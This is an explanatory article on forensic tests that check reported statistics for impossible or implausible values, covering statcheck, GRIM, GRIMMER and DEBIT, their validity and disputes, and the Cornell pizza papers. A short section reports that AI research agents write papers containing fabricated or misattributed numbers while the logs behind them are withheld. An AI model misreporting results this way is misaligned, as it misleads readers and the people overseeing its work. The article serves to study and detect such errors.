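# Forensic consistency tests for impossible or implausible reported statistics

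## What the tests check and what a flag means

Forensic consistency tests are calculations that check the numbers printed in a research paper against one another. Most need no access to the study itself. A reader with the paper and a calculator can sometimes show that no group of the stated size could have produced a reported average, or that a reported probability does not follow from the statistical test printed beside it. Related tests flag numbers that are possible but would be rare in honest data. Researchers call this work forensic metascience. They have done much of it on psychology and medicine, where authors seldom publish their raw data (the individual measurements). Readers instead get summary statistics that the authors computed from those data: means, standard deviations, counts, test statistics and p-values.

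### A table whose numbers constrain one another

Take an invented experiment. Fifty people drink either coffee or water and then rate their alertness in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The authors report this:

| Group | People | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 25 | 4.36 | 1.22 |
| Water | 25 | 3.52 | 1.29 |

Under the table they add the result of a t-test: t(48) = 2.36, p = .022.

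The mean is the sum of a group's ratings divided by the number of people in it. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the ratings scatter around the mean. To get it, one squares each rating's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of people, and takes the square root. The t-test compares the two means. Its t value is the difference between them, divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce in groups of this size and spread:

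t = (4.36 − 3.52) / √(1.22²/25 + 1.29²/25)

The 48 in brackets is the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about scatter. It equals the fifty ratings minus one for each of the two means. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the drink made no difference. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below .05.

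That makes nine numbers, and three of them (48, 2.36 and .022) follow from the other six. Those six also constrain one another. Twenty-five whole-number ratings have a whole-number sum, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. This smallest step is the granularity of the mean. A mean of 4.36 is possible because it equals 109/25, but 4.38 is not. The mean in turn limits the SD. Ratings that average 4.36 vary most when fourteen people answer 7 and eleven answer 1, which gives the largest possible SD, 3.04.

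The formula above gives 2.3655, which rounds to 2.37, but the paper reports 2.36. Neither result is a mistake, because the authors' software used the unrounded SDs, 1.2207 and 1.2949, and the reader has only 1.22 and 1.29. A printed 1.22 could stand for any value from 1.215 to 1.225, which is its rounding interval. A fair check uses the rounding interval of every input to calculate the range of possible results, here 2.33 to 2.40, and flags a reported result only if it falls outside that range. A checker who knows that the ratings were whole numbers can treat the means as exactly 4.36 and 3.52. Only the SDs then remain uncertain, and the range narrows to between 2.36 and 2.37.

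Suppose the paper had reported t(48) = 3.26. That value is inconsistent with the means and SDs, but the mismatch alone does not show which number is wrong. The rest of the table sometimes helps. A t of 3.26 would have a p-value of about .002, so if the printed p is .022, it is consistent with the t of 2.36 calculated from the means and SDs, and someone probably swapped two digits. If the paper had instead printed the correct t with p = .22, the error would have moved the result across the .05 threshold. This is a decision error, which matters more because a reader who trusts the p-value draws the wrong conclusion about coffee.

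### Impossible and improbable

These are all consistency tests, which check whether reported numbers can all be true together. A failure proves only that at least one number is wrong or that one of the assumptions behind the check is wrong, for example that the ratings were whole numbers or that all twenty-five people answered.

A plausibility test measures how improbable the reported numbers are under a model of honest data. Suppose the coffee researchers ran five such experiments and reported ten SDs, all between 1.21 and 1.23. Each SD is possible, but SDs vary from sample to sample, just as means do. In groups of 25 with roughly bell-shaped ratings, they would typically vary by about 0.18 even if the true spread were the same in every group, so it would be very unlikely for all ten to fall within 0.02 of each other.

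A result can fail a plausibility test and still be possible under the test's model, so failure is a matter of degree and somebody has to choose the cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, a screener who checks 10,000 sound papers should expect to flag about ten. The share of genuine, correct results that a test flags is its false-positive rate. The model can also be wrong. If an author calculates one SD from all the groups combined and reports it in every row, the repeated value will look suspicious even though the author has only left out a footnote.

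Working checklists also distinguish impossible values from implausible ones. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, list 21 checks for people who review randomised trials. One is whether the means and variances of whole-number data are "impossible", and others are whether baseline or outcome data are "implausible". Jung, Hussey and Elson, in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, use the same two words for what their software finds.

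The tests require quite different information. A reader can recompute a p-value from the paper alone if it reports the test statistic and degrees of freedom. Showing that a mean is impossible also requires knowing the measurement scale, and the group must be small. *Statistical heartburn*, a 2017 critique of four nutrition papers, explains that a mean of whole numbers printed to two decimals can be inconsistent only if the sample is below 100, because above that the possible means are closer together than the rounding can distinguish. Comparing SDs requires a model of sampling and usually a computer simulation.

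Other plausibility tests need the raw data. Some check how often each leading digit occurs, and others check whether variables that are normally related are also related in the suspect data set. These tests can be powerful, but they are the hardest to use. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, say the leading-digit test needs at least about 250 observations and judge that psychological data rarely meet its other conditions. The raw data are also often unavailable. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a study of trials in COVID-19 reviews, found implausible patterns hard to detect without individual participants' data or advanced statistical forensics, and reviewers rarely have either.

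### What can cause a flag

A flag is a failed test before anyone has established its cause. Honest authors can produce one in many ways, and the coffee table is enough to show several:

| What happened | What the authors print | Why a test fails |
|---|---|---|
| A typist swaps two digits | Coffee mean 4.63 | 25 whole-number ratings can average 4.60 or 4.64, nothing between |
| One coffee drinker skips the question, and the table still has 25 people | Coffee mean 4.42 (106/24) | The nearest possible means for 25 people are 4.40 and 4.44 |
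| The scale allowed half points, and the paper omits this | Coffee mean 4.38 (109.5/25) | Impossible for whole numbers |
| The authors run a one-sided test and do not mention it | p = .011 | The two-sided p-value for t(48) = 2.36 is .022 |
| The authors print standard errors under the heading "SD" | 0.24 and 0.26 | SDs that small would give a t of about 12 |
| An author makes up the mean | Coffee mean 4.42 | The nearest possible means for 25 people are 4.40 and 4.44 |

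The made-up mean and the skipped question leave exactly the same trace. Nothing on the page separates them.

Ordinary carelessness can cause reporting errors. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* attributes them to typos or misread software output, and in some cases perhaps to deliberate misreporting. *Multibridge*, a paper on statistical software, mentions copying and pasting. Rounding can also cause discrepancies, because a mean of exactly 0.125 can become 0.12 or 0.13 depending on the convention. *Statistical heartburn* accepted both roundings.

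Honest data can also fail plausibility tests. Heart-failure patients who weigh themselves at home tend to report round figures, so too many of their readings end in 0 or 5, which is also a classic warning sign of invented data. *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* used a method from fraud detection to estimate how many readings the patients had rounded.

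Establishing the cause of a flag usually takes evidence from outside the numbers. In ESPS2, a large trial of stroke prevention, one investigator had invented patients' treatment. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* reanalysed the trial's raw data and found that this investigator's centre stood out from all the others, with a p-value of about 0.00007. But the evidence that proved the fraud beyond reasonable doubt included blood tests showing that the patients had never received the drugs.

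This gap between flag and cause affects how the field describes its purpose. James Heathers, one of the people who devised the tests, wrote the free textbook *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025). According to its abstract, a forensic analysis evaluates a paper's consistency in order to modify trust in it. The analysis is not designed to find fraud, which is "simply the loudest consequence". Accusations carry legal risk, but Heathers's position also fits the arithmetic. A reader who learns that the coffee mean is impossible has good reason to rely on the paper less, whatever the cause.

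Wilkinson and colleagues, including Heathers, state that their checklist is not a diagnostic test for fraud, because honest error can rarely be ruled out, but they recommend that reviewers exclude any trial that raises serious concerns. They set no threshold for how many failed checks make a trial untrustworthy, and they advise writing to its authors. The earlier trial-screening scheme in *Do simple screening statistical tools help to detect reporting bias?* treats a warning as a reason to ask for the raw data.

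The absence of flags is even weaker evidence. The coffee drinking and the fifty ratings in the table above are invented, but the table's numbers are perfectly consistent with one another.

### From trial monitoring to papers written by AI

The checks began in the offices that coordinate clinical trials, where statisticians had the raw data and compared hospitals, at first by simple summaries such as means and standard deviations. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, used programs that searched for odd final digits, visits dated to weekends or holidays, and extreme variances, and tried them on a trial with planted errors and fake patients. Checks of published summaries followed soon after, mainly in psychology. Crone and Green recount that the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn exposed two psychologists partly through standard deviations that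 were too similar. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, introduced statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values, and ran it on more than 250,000 of them. Nick Brown and Heathers published GRIM, a test for impossible means, in 2017, and critics soon used it and related checks to find at least 150 inconsistencies in four papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. Heathers's textbook of February 2025 gathered the scattered methods, with computer code. Harvey Motulsky's *Book Review* describes its methods as ranging from checking that percentages add up to 100 to rebuilding whole samples.

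All of this assumed a human author, whom a suspicious reader could at least write to. AI agents, which are language models that run code and use other tools over many steps, now carry out experiments and write complete papers about them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that a human analyst can answer questions about a report, whereas readers of an agent's report often never see the code or logs behind it. Logs are files that a computation writes while it runs, which a reader can use to trace a reported number to its source. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that automated checkers given the logs caught nearly all the failed runs that experimenters had planted.

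Developers of these systems often withhold that evidence. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems for automated research and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run. Journals and conferences also usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI-generated work, according to Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, who spoke to Scientific American. When Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 135 papers for *Into the Unknown*, 114 failed an integrity check.

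A reader of an AI-written paper who has no logs can check only the printed numbers and the constraints that connect them, as earlier readers of psychology papers did. The existing tests still apply, since arithmetic does not depend on who wrote the table, but it is less clear how much they catch. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a detector for AI-fabricated tables, calls statcheck and the GRIM family powerful when their assumptions hold, but notes that they were not designed for papers that a language model can produce in full.

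Alfaqeeh and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Some wrong numbers in agents' papers are fabricated, meaning that no measurement or computation produced them. Others are misattributed, meaning that the agent computed them for a different experiment, metric or run. If an agent ran the coffee experiment twice and reported the complete results of the wrong run, every mean would be possible and the p-value would follow from its t. A consistency test would not flag these results, because it checks whether the numbers fit together and cannot check which run they came from.

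## Recomputing p-values with statcheck

The p-value is the easiest of the nine numbers in the coffee table to check, because the t value and the degrees of freedom determine it. Psychologists used to do this by hand. Michèle Nuijten, a methodologist at Tilburg University, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's podcast *The Integrity of Psychological Research* that colleagues had checked more than a thousand p-values this way, slow work in which it was easy to make new mistakes. Nuijten and a friend, Sacha Epskamp, automated the check with a free program, statcheck. Anyone can upload a paper to its website and get a list of flagged results within seconds.

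### From a printed line to a verdict

statcheck converts the article to plain text and searches it for strings of characters that fit a fixed pattern. The pattern is the format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes for reporting a test: a letter for the type of test, the degrees of freedom in brackets, the value, a comma and the p-value, as in "t(28) = 2.20, p = .04". According to the package's page, *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values*, the current version is 1.6.1. It recognises t-tests, correlations, F-tests (which can compare several means at once), chi-square tests (usually on counts), Z-tests and the Q-tests of meta-analysis. All the parts must be present. The statcheck website warns that a semicolon in place of the comma is enough to hide a result, and that the program usually cannot find results in tables.

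From the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, statcheck recomputes the p-value. If there is no true difference, the probability of a t of 2.20 or more with 28 degrees of freedom is .0181. By default the program treats the test as two-tailed (two-sided) and doubles this figure:

p = 2 × P(t₂₈ ≥ 2.20) = 2 × .0181 = .036

A test statistic reported as 2.20 could have been rounded from any value between 2.195 and 2.205, which puts the p-value between .0358 and .0366. statcheck compares the printed p-value with this range, to the number of decimals printed. If they disagree, it checks whether the printed and recomputed p-values fall on the same side of .05.

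| The paper prints | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .04 | Consistent | The whole range rounds to .04 |
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .02 | Inconsistency | .02 is outside the range, but .02 and .036 are both significant |
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .06 | Decision error | .06 is not significant and .036 is |

(The developers' older papers call a decision error a "gross inconsistency".)

The allowance for rounding favours authors who print fewer digits. Nuijten and colleagues give the example "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 has a p-value of .055, which contradicts the claim. But 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, whose p-value is .0498, so statcheck does not flag the line. It also does not flag "t(99) = 1.95, p = .05" when the result is reported as a significant difference, because the recomputed value of .054 rounds to .05. According to the statcheck manual, a human reader might still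 question the claim.

One-tailed tests cause more trouble. They count deviations only in the direction that the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the effect goes that way, and the printed result doesn't show whether a test was one-tailed. statcheck has an option, switched off by default on the website, that searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds any of these words, it accepts every result that would be consistent as a one-tailed test. Half of .036 is .018, which rounds to .02, so the "p = .02" in the table above would pass if the article used "directional" about a different analysis. When an effect runs against the prediction, the correct one-tailed p-value is 1 − p/2, here .98, but statcheck wrongly flags it even with the option on.

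As with the coffee table, the p-value may not be the wrong number. Nuijten and colleagues mention "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001", where the author meant 12.03. Here statcheck reports a dramatic decision error, although the p-value and the conclusion are right. In the podcast, Nuijten is more suspicious of a p-value reported as below .05 that comes out as .06 when recomputed, because the author had something to gain from the discrepancy, tiny as it is.

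### How common the errors are

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. The program could read results in 16,695 of them, which gave 258,105 p-values. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained at least one decision error.

The rates for single p-values are much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%. Half of all papers can contain an error because a paper typically reports about eleven tests. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, whose articles averaged 23 tests, had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%), although on average only 9.0% of the p-values in an article were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates in the sample. A ranking of journals therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the share of articles or the share of p-values.

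Most of these errors are probably accidents, since, as Nuijten and colleagues observe, nobody gains by turning .38 into .37. But decision errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). If every recomputed value were correct, the share of significant results in these journals would fall from 76.6% to 74.4%. Some authors may round p-values down on purpose, a practice that about a fifth of psychologists admitted to in an earlier survey. Others may not double-check a result they were hoping for. Journals could also produce this pattern, even if every error were accidental, by accepting papers in which an error made a result significant. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Error rates held steady or fell over the 29 years, which counts against the idea that reporting was getting worse.

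Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found nearly the same rates in thirteen linguistics journals: 49% of the articles that statcheck could assess had an inconsistency and 12% had a decision error. They also read a sample of 164 decision errors in context to see whether the authors had merely mistyped a symbol. In 132 (85%) of the 155 cases they could interpret, the authors' conclusion followed the printed p-value rather than the recomputed one. Etemady and Roettger take these to be errors that may have affected a theoretical claim. That is a little too strong, because if the authors had only mistyped the test statistic, such as 1.203 for 12.03, their conclusion would also follow the printed p-value and would be correct.

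### Checking statcheck against human coders

All these rates depend on how often statcheck's flags are right. Its developers tested this in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), using results that Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues had already coded by hand for a study of data sharing. The coders had gone through the results sections of articles from two psychology journals and kept only complete t, F and chi-square tests reported as significant. Without one article that had since been retracted for misconduct, the set contained 1,120 results from 48 articles. Statcheck found 685 of them (61.2%).

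On those 685 results, sensitivity (the share of real inconsistencies that the program flagged) was between 85.3% and 100%. Specificity, the share of consistent results that it left alone, was between 96.0% and 100%, so the false-positive rate was at most 4%. The ranges reflect different settings and different definitions of an error. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, reprints the counts behind them:

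| Definition of an inconsistency | One-tailed option | Correct flags | False flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Off | 34 | 26 | 0 |
| Lenient | On | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Strict | Off | 52 | 8 | 0 |
| Strict | On | 47 | 1 | 5 |

With the one-tailed option on, statcheck flagged 48 results. By the lenient definition 29 of those flags were correct, and by the strict one 47 were. The difference comes from eighteen results that reasonable people could classify either way. Seven were reported as "p = .000", which is impossible because a p-value is never exactly zero, though most readers would understand it as "very small". The other eleven had a corrected p-value printed beside uncorrected degrees of freedom.

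The option made a clearer difference for decision errors. Six of fourteen flags were false without it, whereas all seven flags were correct with it, although the program missed one error. However, the sample contains very few decision errors. It also cannot show how well statcheck handles significant results misreported as nonsignificant, because the coders kept only results reported as significant.

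The hand coding also had errors. Pleunes, who tested a language model as a replacement for the pattern matching, found 45 results in the reference set that should have been excluded because they had no printed p-value, and five eligible results that the coders had missed. The published validity table listed five false flags in its last row, which did not match the percentages. The developers corrected the number to one after Pleunes wrote to them.

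### The dispute over corrected p-values

The eleven corrected results had been contentious since October 2016, when the experimental psychologist Thomas Schmidt posted *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) in reply to the prevalence study. He argued that the program cannot handle corrected p-values and therefore tends to flag authors who analysed their data properly.

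Corrections can make a reported p-value inconsistent with the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across three tests, the Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with .05/3, or .0167. Some researchers instead multiply each p-value by three and keep the .05 threshold. The decision is the same, but they report a p-value of .01 as .03, which no longer matches the test statistic. The Greenhouse–Geisser and Huynh–Feldt corrections, used in experiments that measure the same people several times, shrink the degrees of freedom. If an author reports the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, it will not match the recomputed one.

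Nuijten and colleagues had at first considered the effect of corrections negligible, because a search of their 30,717 articles found the word "Bonferroni" in only 96. In the validity study, the developers conceded that corrections were more common than that. They examined articles selected for five types of correction and found 798 inconsistent results, 97 of which (12.2%) were associated with a correction. Corrections therefore cannot explain why half of all papers contain an inconsistency. For Greenhouse–Geisser, however, the share was 33.3%. Schmidt's objection has little effect on the prevalence figures, but it considerably weakens any verdict on a single paper with repeated measurements, where a flag may well mean only that the author printed the wrong degrees of freedom beside a sound p-value. The developers' manual advises authors to print the corrected degrees of freedom, which would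 avoid the problem.

The argument was heated partly because the flags were public. From late August 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a co-author of the prevalence study, posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 articles to PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers. *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (German Psychological Society, 2016) objected that authors had no chance to check the reports first and that false reports were hard to remove. It advised against using the program at all, even in research, until its error rates were known. *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) replied that the PubPeer project was separate from the prevalence study, that no known bug noticeably affected the study's estimates, and that no diagnostic tool is perfectly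 accurate. It also defended public comments because the team's private letters to authors about errors had never led to a documented correction.

The developers had the better case on the research, because a false-positive rate of a few per cent hardly affects an average over 258,105 p-values. The society was more persuasive about the reports. Real inconsistencies are also uncommon, so the same rate can make a large share of the individual flags wrong, as the lenient rows of the table show.

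### What the program does not find

The validity study calculated statcheck's sensitivity without the 39% of results that the program failed to find. Schmidt recalculated it with them included, and the arithmetic is in a reader's comment under Nuijten (2018), *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*. With the one-tailed option on and the lenient definition, statcheck flagged 29 real inconsistencies and missed 5. If 5% of the unread results were also inconsistent, they contained about 22 more, and statcheck would have caught 29 of 56, a sensitivity of 52%.

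Both figures are correct, but they suit different users. Someone studying error rates across a literature can accept that some results go unread, provided that those results are no more error-prone than the rest, and Nuijten and colleagues found no sign that they are. For an author checking a manuscript for errors, the 52% is the relevant figure. The comment also argues against relying on the overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% that the developers often quote. About 95% of the results in the sample were consistent, so accepting every result unchecked would have been nearly as accurate.

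Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 invented test results. It missed every example of 21 ways of writing a result, including those with square brackets, a double space after the comma, or an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It also misread some results. For example, it treated the R2 in "R2(12)=.3, p<.05", which describes how well a model fits, as a chi-square, computed a p-value of 1 and reported a decision error. Böschen's strongest point is that many typing errors, which a spellchecker is meant to catch, break the pattern statcheck searches for, so the program skips the line without comment. It did not flag a string with a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, both of which are impossible.

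Böschen wrote a competing extraction tool, and invented strings cannot show how often such lines occur in real papers. The detection rate of about 60% in psychology journals, which the developers have published from the start, is a better guide to that. The R version also reports what proportion of the p-values in a text belonged to results it could read in full, which gives users some warning of missed results. Coverage is likely to be worse outside psychology, since few journals in other fields use APA style.

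### What happened when journals adopted it

Some journals and publishers, including the psychology publisher PsychOpen, now run statcheck on papers before publication. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, tested whether this reduces errors. They compared articles published before and after *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* adopted statcheck with articles from the same periods in two similar journals that did not. The preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results. Inconsistencies and decision errors both fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

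Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support, which seems right. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, and an editor who cares enough to adopt it may tighten other rules too. *Psychological Science* had also begun to award badges to papers with public data. The study measured success with statcheck itself, so the decline shows only that fewer reported results failed the check. Some authors could have corrected a mistyped t value, while others could have changed the p-value until the flag disappeared.

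## Impossible means and standard deviations: GRIM, GRIMMER and DEBIT

statcheck takes the printed test statistic as given, so it cannot notice that the means behind it are wrong. When Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown ran it on the four papers from Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, as they describe in *Statistical heartburn*, it found no errors at all, partly because most of the results were in tables. Many of the inconsistencies they did find were means that fell into the gaps between possible values, as a coffee mean of 4.38 would.

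### Means that no group can produce

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, explain this with an invented experiment. Twenty-eight students drink cherry Kool-Aid, 27 drink plain water, and all of them rate from 1 to 7 how likely it is that pigs can fly. The paper gives the Kool-Aid group a mean of 5.19. As with the coffee ratings, the answers must have a whole-number total. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the total can only be 145 or 146:

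145/28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146/28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

No set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19. The name GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

When answers are whole numbers, the possible means for N people are 1/N apart, or 1/(N × K) apart if each person's score is the average of K questions. Brown and Heathers imagine 21 people who rate how rich, famous and successful they feel, with the three answers averaged into a "fabulousness" score. Possible means are then 1/63 apart, so a mean of 3.77 is impossible, because 237/63 rounds to 3.76 and 238/63 to 3.78. Adding the three answers instead of averaging them would make each score a whole number, so possible means would be 1/21 apart.

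GRIM does not use the scale's minimum and maximum, which matter more for methods that reconstruct a whole sample from its summary statistics. It works for any whole-number count and is especially useful for percentages. A percentage reported to one decimal place is a proportion reported to three, so GRIM can test groups of up to 1,000. For example, 29.1% of 847 people cannot have agreed, because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%. The same arithmetic applies to the share of test questions that a machine-learning model answers correctly.

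### How many wrong means get through

The rounding interval of 5.19 runs from 5.185 to 5.195. Multiplied by 28, it becomes 145.18 to 145.46, which is 0.28 wide. Whole numbers are 1 apart, so a range of this width has a 28% chance of containing one. For means with two decimals the width is always N × 0.01, which gives the test's pass rate:

chance that an arbitrary mean passes = N/100, for N below 100

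With N people, K questions and D decimals, an invented mean has an N × K/10ᴰ chance of passing, up to a maximum of 1. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) gives the chance of failing instead, which is 1 minus this value. For one question and two decimals, an invented mean fails 90% of the time with ten people and half the time with fifty. At 100 people every mean passes. Averaged scales reach that limit with fewer people, since five questions put to 25 people already give steps of 1/125. Anaya therefore wanted journals to print more decimals, if only in a supplement.

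Errors in larger samples are more likely to be caught when a paper reports several means. If a paper has six wrong means from groups of 75, each has a 75% chance of passing, but the chance that all six pass is only 17.8%. The formula assumes that the wrong digits are arbitrary, but a particular slip may be easy or impossible to detect. *Statistical heartburn* gives the example of 58 people whose true mean is 4.28, where a misprint of 4.27 fails but 4.26 passes. Means computed from invented ratings, like those in the table about coffee, always pass, as Anaya acknowledges.

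The t value beside a failed mean can help explain what went wrong. If someone mistypes a mean when copying it into the paper, the printed t will not match it, because the software computed t from the raw data. In the Kool-Aid experiment, the printed t of 3.56 follows exactly from two impossible means (the water group's 3.87 is impossible too). Brown and Heathers regard this combination as much more worrying than a lone impossible mean, because it suggests that somebody calculated t from made-up means. In their story, the cheating author had added 0.40 to one mean and subtracted 0.40 from the other, which changed the p-value from .17 to below .001. They then print what the author should have written, but its mean of 4.27 for the 27 water drinkers is also impossible, because 115/27 is 4.26 and 116/27 is 4.30.

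### Standard deviations

SDs have gaps too, though the square root hides them. Anaya found the gaps by having a computer list the variances (squared SDs) of large numbers of small whole-number data sets. From a sample size of five upwards, the decimals repeated in a fixed pattern, and each variance occurred only with certain means. Anaya turned these patterns into a test and called it GRIMMER. Allard (2018), in *Analytic-GRIMMER*, replaced the lists with algebra. If m is the mean, s the SD, n the number of people and Q the sum of their squared answers, then

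Q = (n − 1) × s² + n × m²

Q, the sum of the squared answers, has to be a whole number because each answer is a whole number. It also has to be odd or even to match the total of the answers. Squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so both sums contain the same number of odd terms.

Suppose that ten people have a mean rating of 3.50. Their total is 35, and n × m² is 122.5. Three possible SDs, with the rounding interval of each carried through the formula, give the following:

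| Printed SD | Q must lie between | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 131.41 and 131.59 | Impossible, because there is no whole number in the range |
| 1.03 | 131.96 and 132.14 | Impossible, because 132 is even and the total, 35, is odd |
| 0.97 | 130.88 and 131.06 | Possible, with Q = 131 |

The ratings 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 0.97. The next possible SD for ten whole-number ratings with that mean is 1.08, so any reported SD from 0.98 to 1.07 would be an error. If each score is the average of K questions, the mean and SD must first be multiplied by K to convert the scores back to whole-number totals.

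GRIMMER's pass rate follows from the same algebra. The range for Q is about 0.02 × (n − 1) × s wide, and the acceptable values are 2 apart, so an arbitrary SD passes with a probability of roughly (n − 1) × s/100. For ten people and an SD near 1, that is 9%. Unlike GRIM's pass rate, this one depends on the size of the SD, which explains Anaya's simulation results. With 51 or more people, no SD above 2 failed, but even with 99 people, 56% of the combinations with an SD below 1 did. Allard tried every combination of mean and SD for samples of 5 to 50 people, and about half of those that passed GRIM failed GRIMMER.

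The algebra can also recover digits lost to rounding. For the coffee group, the only whole number in the range for Q is 511, which gives the unrounded SD of 1.2207. The same method recovers the water group's SD, so a reader can confirm the printed t of 2.36 exactly without the raw data.

The full GRIMMER test requires a mean that passes GRIM. It also assumes that the SD was computed by dividing by n − 1. Some software divides by n, and an SD computed that way can fail the test even if nobody mistyped anything.

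### Yes/no data

With yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, the mean determines the SD completely. Since 1 and 0 are their own squares, the sum of squares equals the total, and the formula reduces to

SD = √( n/(n − 1) × m × (1 − m) )

Heathers and Brown call this check DEBIT, short for descriptive binary test. It mostly applies to papers that list coded variables, such as women = 1 and men = 0, with a mean and SD for each. The *DEBIT* guide to scrutiny, a free software package for these tests, has an example with 1,683 people, a mean of 0.19 and an SD of 0.35. With a mean that rounds to 0.19, the SD could only be 0.39 or 0.40.

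A sample of 1,683 is far too large for GRIM with two decimals. DEBIT still works because it compares the reported SD with the value a formula gives, and does not depend on gaps between possible means. DEBIT is least sensitive to a wrong mean when the answers split about evenly, because the SD hardly changes with the mean in that range. In the same sample, an SD of 0.50 is compatible with any mean from 0.43 to 0.57.

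### What Brown and Heathers found in psychology journals

To try out GRIM, Brown and Heathers collected 260 articles published between 2011 and 2015 in three leading psychology journals. All contained the word "Likert" (a Likert scale is a rating scale, typically from "disagree" to "agree"). They could test only 71, as most of the others had no suitable data or had groups that were too large. Of the 71, 36 (50.7%) contained at least one mean or percentage that appeared impossible. Brown and Heathers rated the problems as minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16. In some of those 16, more than half of the numbers they could test were inconsistent.

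They then requested the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. They received data sets for eight articles and enough detail to check the means in a ninth. All nine articles contained real reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind that GRIM detects.

The most common cause was a wrong sample size. Some participants had skipped a question, or researchers had excluded people from the analysis but still included them in the printed count. One author's spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so the second condition's average included the mean and SD of the first condition as if they were two more participants. Two articles needed extensive corrections. In one case Brown and Heathers were partly at fault, because they had mistaken an average of several questions for a single rating.

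These cases show that GRIM flags usually point to a real problem, which can have an ordinary cause. They are much weaker evidence of how often the cause is fabrication, because twelve of the 21 authors never provided usable data. Some refused (two in identical words), some promised data but did not send them, and others did not reply or had left academia. Anyone who had invented results would presumably be among these twelve. The figure of 50.7% is also rough. Brown and Heathers counted an article as clear if all its testable means were consistent, even when they could test only a few, which biases the figure downward. Misread scales would bias it upward, and Brown and Heathers could correct these only where they saw the data.

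### The pizza papers

The four Food and Brand Lab papers illustrate these tests. They all report on a single study of diners who paid either $4 or $8 at an Italian buffet. One table divides the diners by price and by how many pieces of pizza they ate, and gives the mean and SD of each group's answers to five statements, such as "I overate". Of the 60 means and SDs in this table, *Statistical heartburn* lists 18 as impossible. A reader can spot some of them without a calculator. The mean of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place, so it must end in 0 when printed to two, but the table gives means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten.

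Some errors pass GRIM but fail GRIMMER. Eighteen diners rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten, with a mean of 3.44 and an SD of 2.47. Their total must be 62, which is even, but the only whole number in the range for Q is 317, which is odd. The paper's next table gives the same group an SD of 2.48, which passes with Q = 318 and an unrounded SD of 2.4787. Somebody apparently truncated this to 2.47 in the first table instead of rounding it. In the $4 groups, five SDs differ between the two tables, always by 0.01. Truncation would explain all five, so these flags mark real but unimportant errors.

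The discrepancies are worse for the $8 groups. Their sizes are 17, 19 and 10 in one table and 19, 21 and 12 in the other, and several means also differ. The groups in the first table add up to 89 people, but the paper reports 95. Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown guessed that the lab had mixed up its results while dividing one project into several papers.

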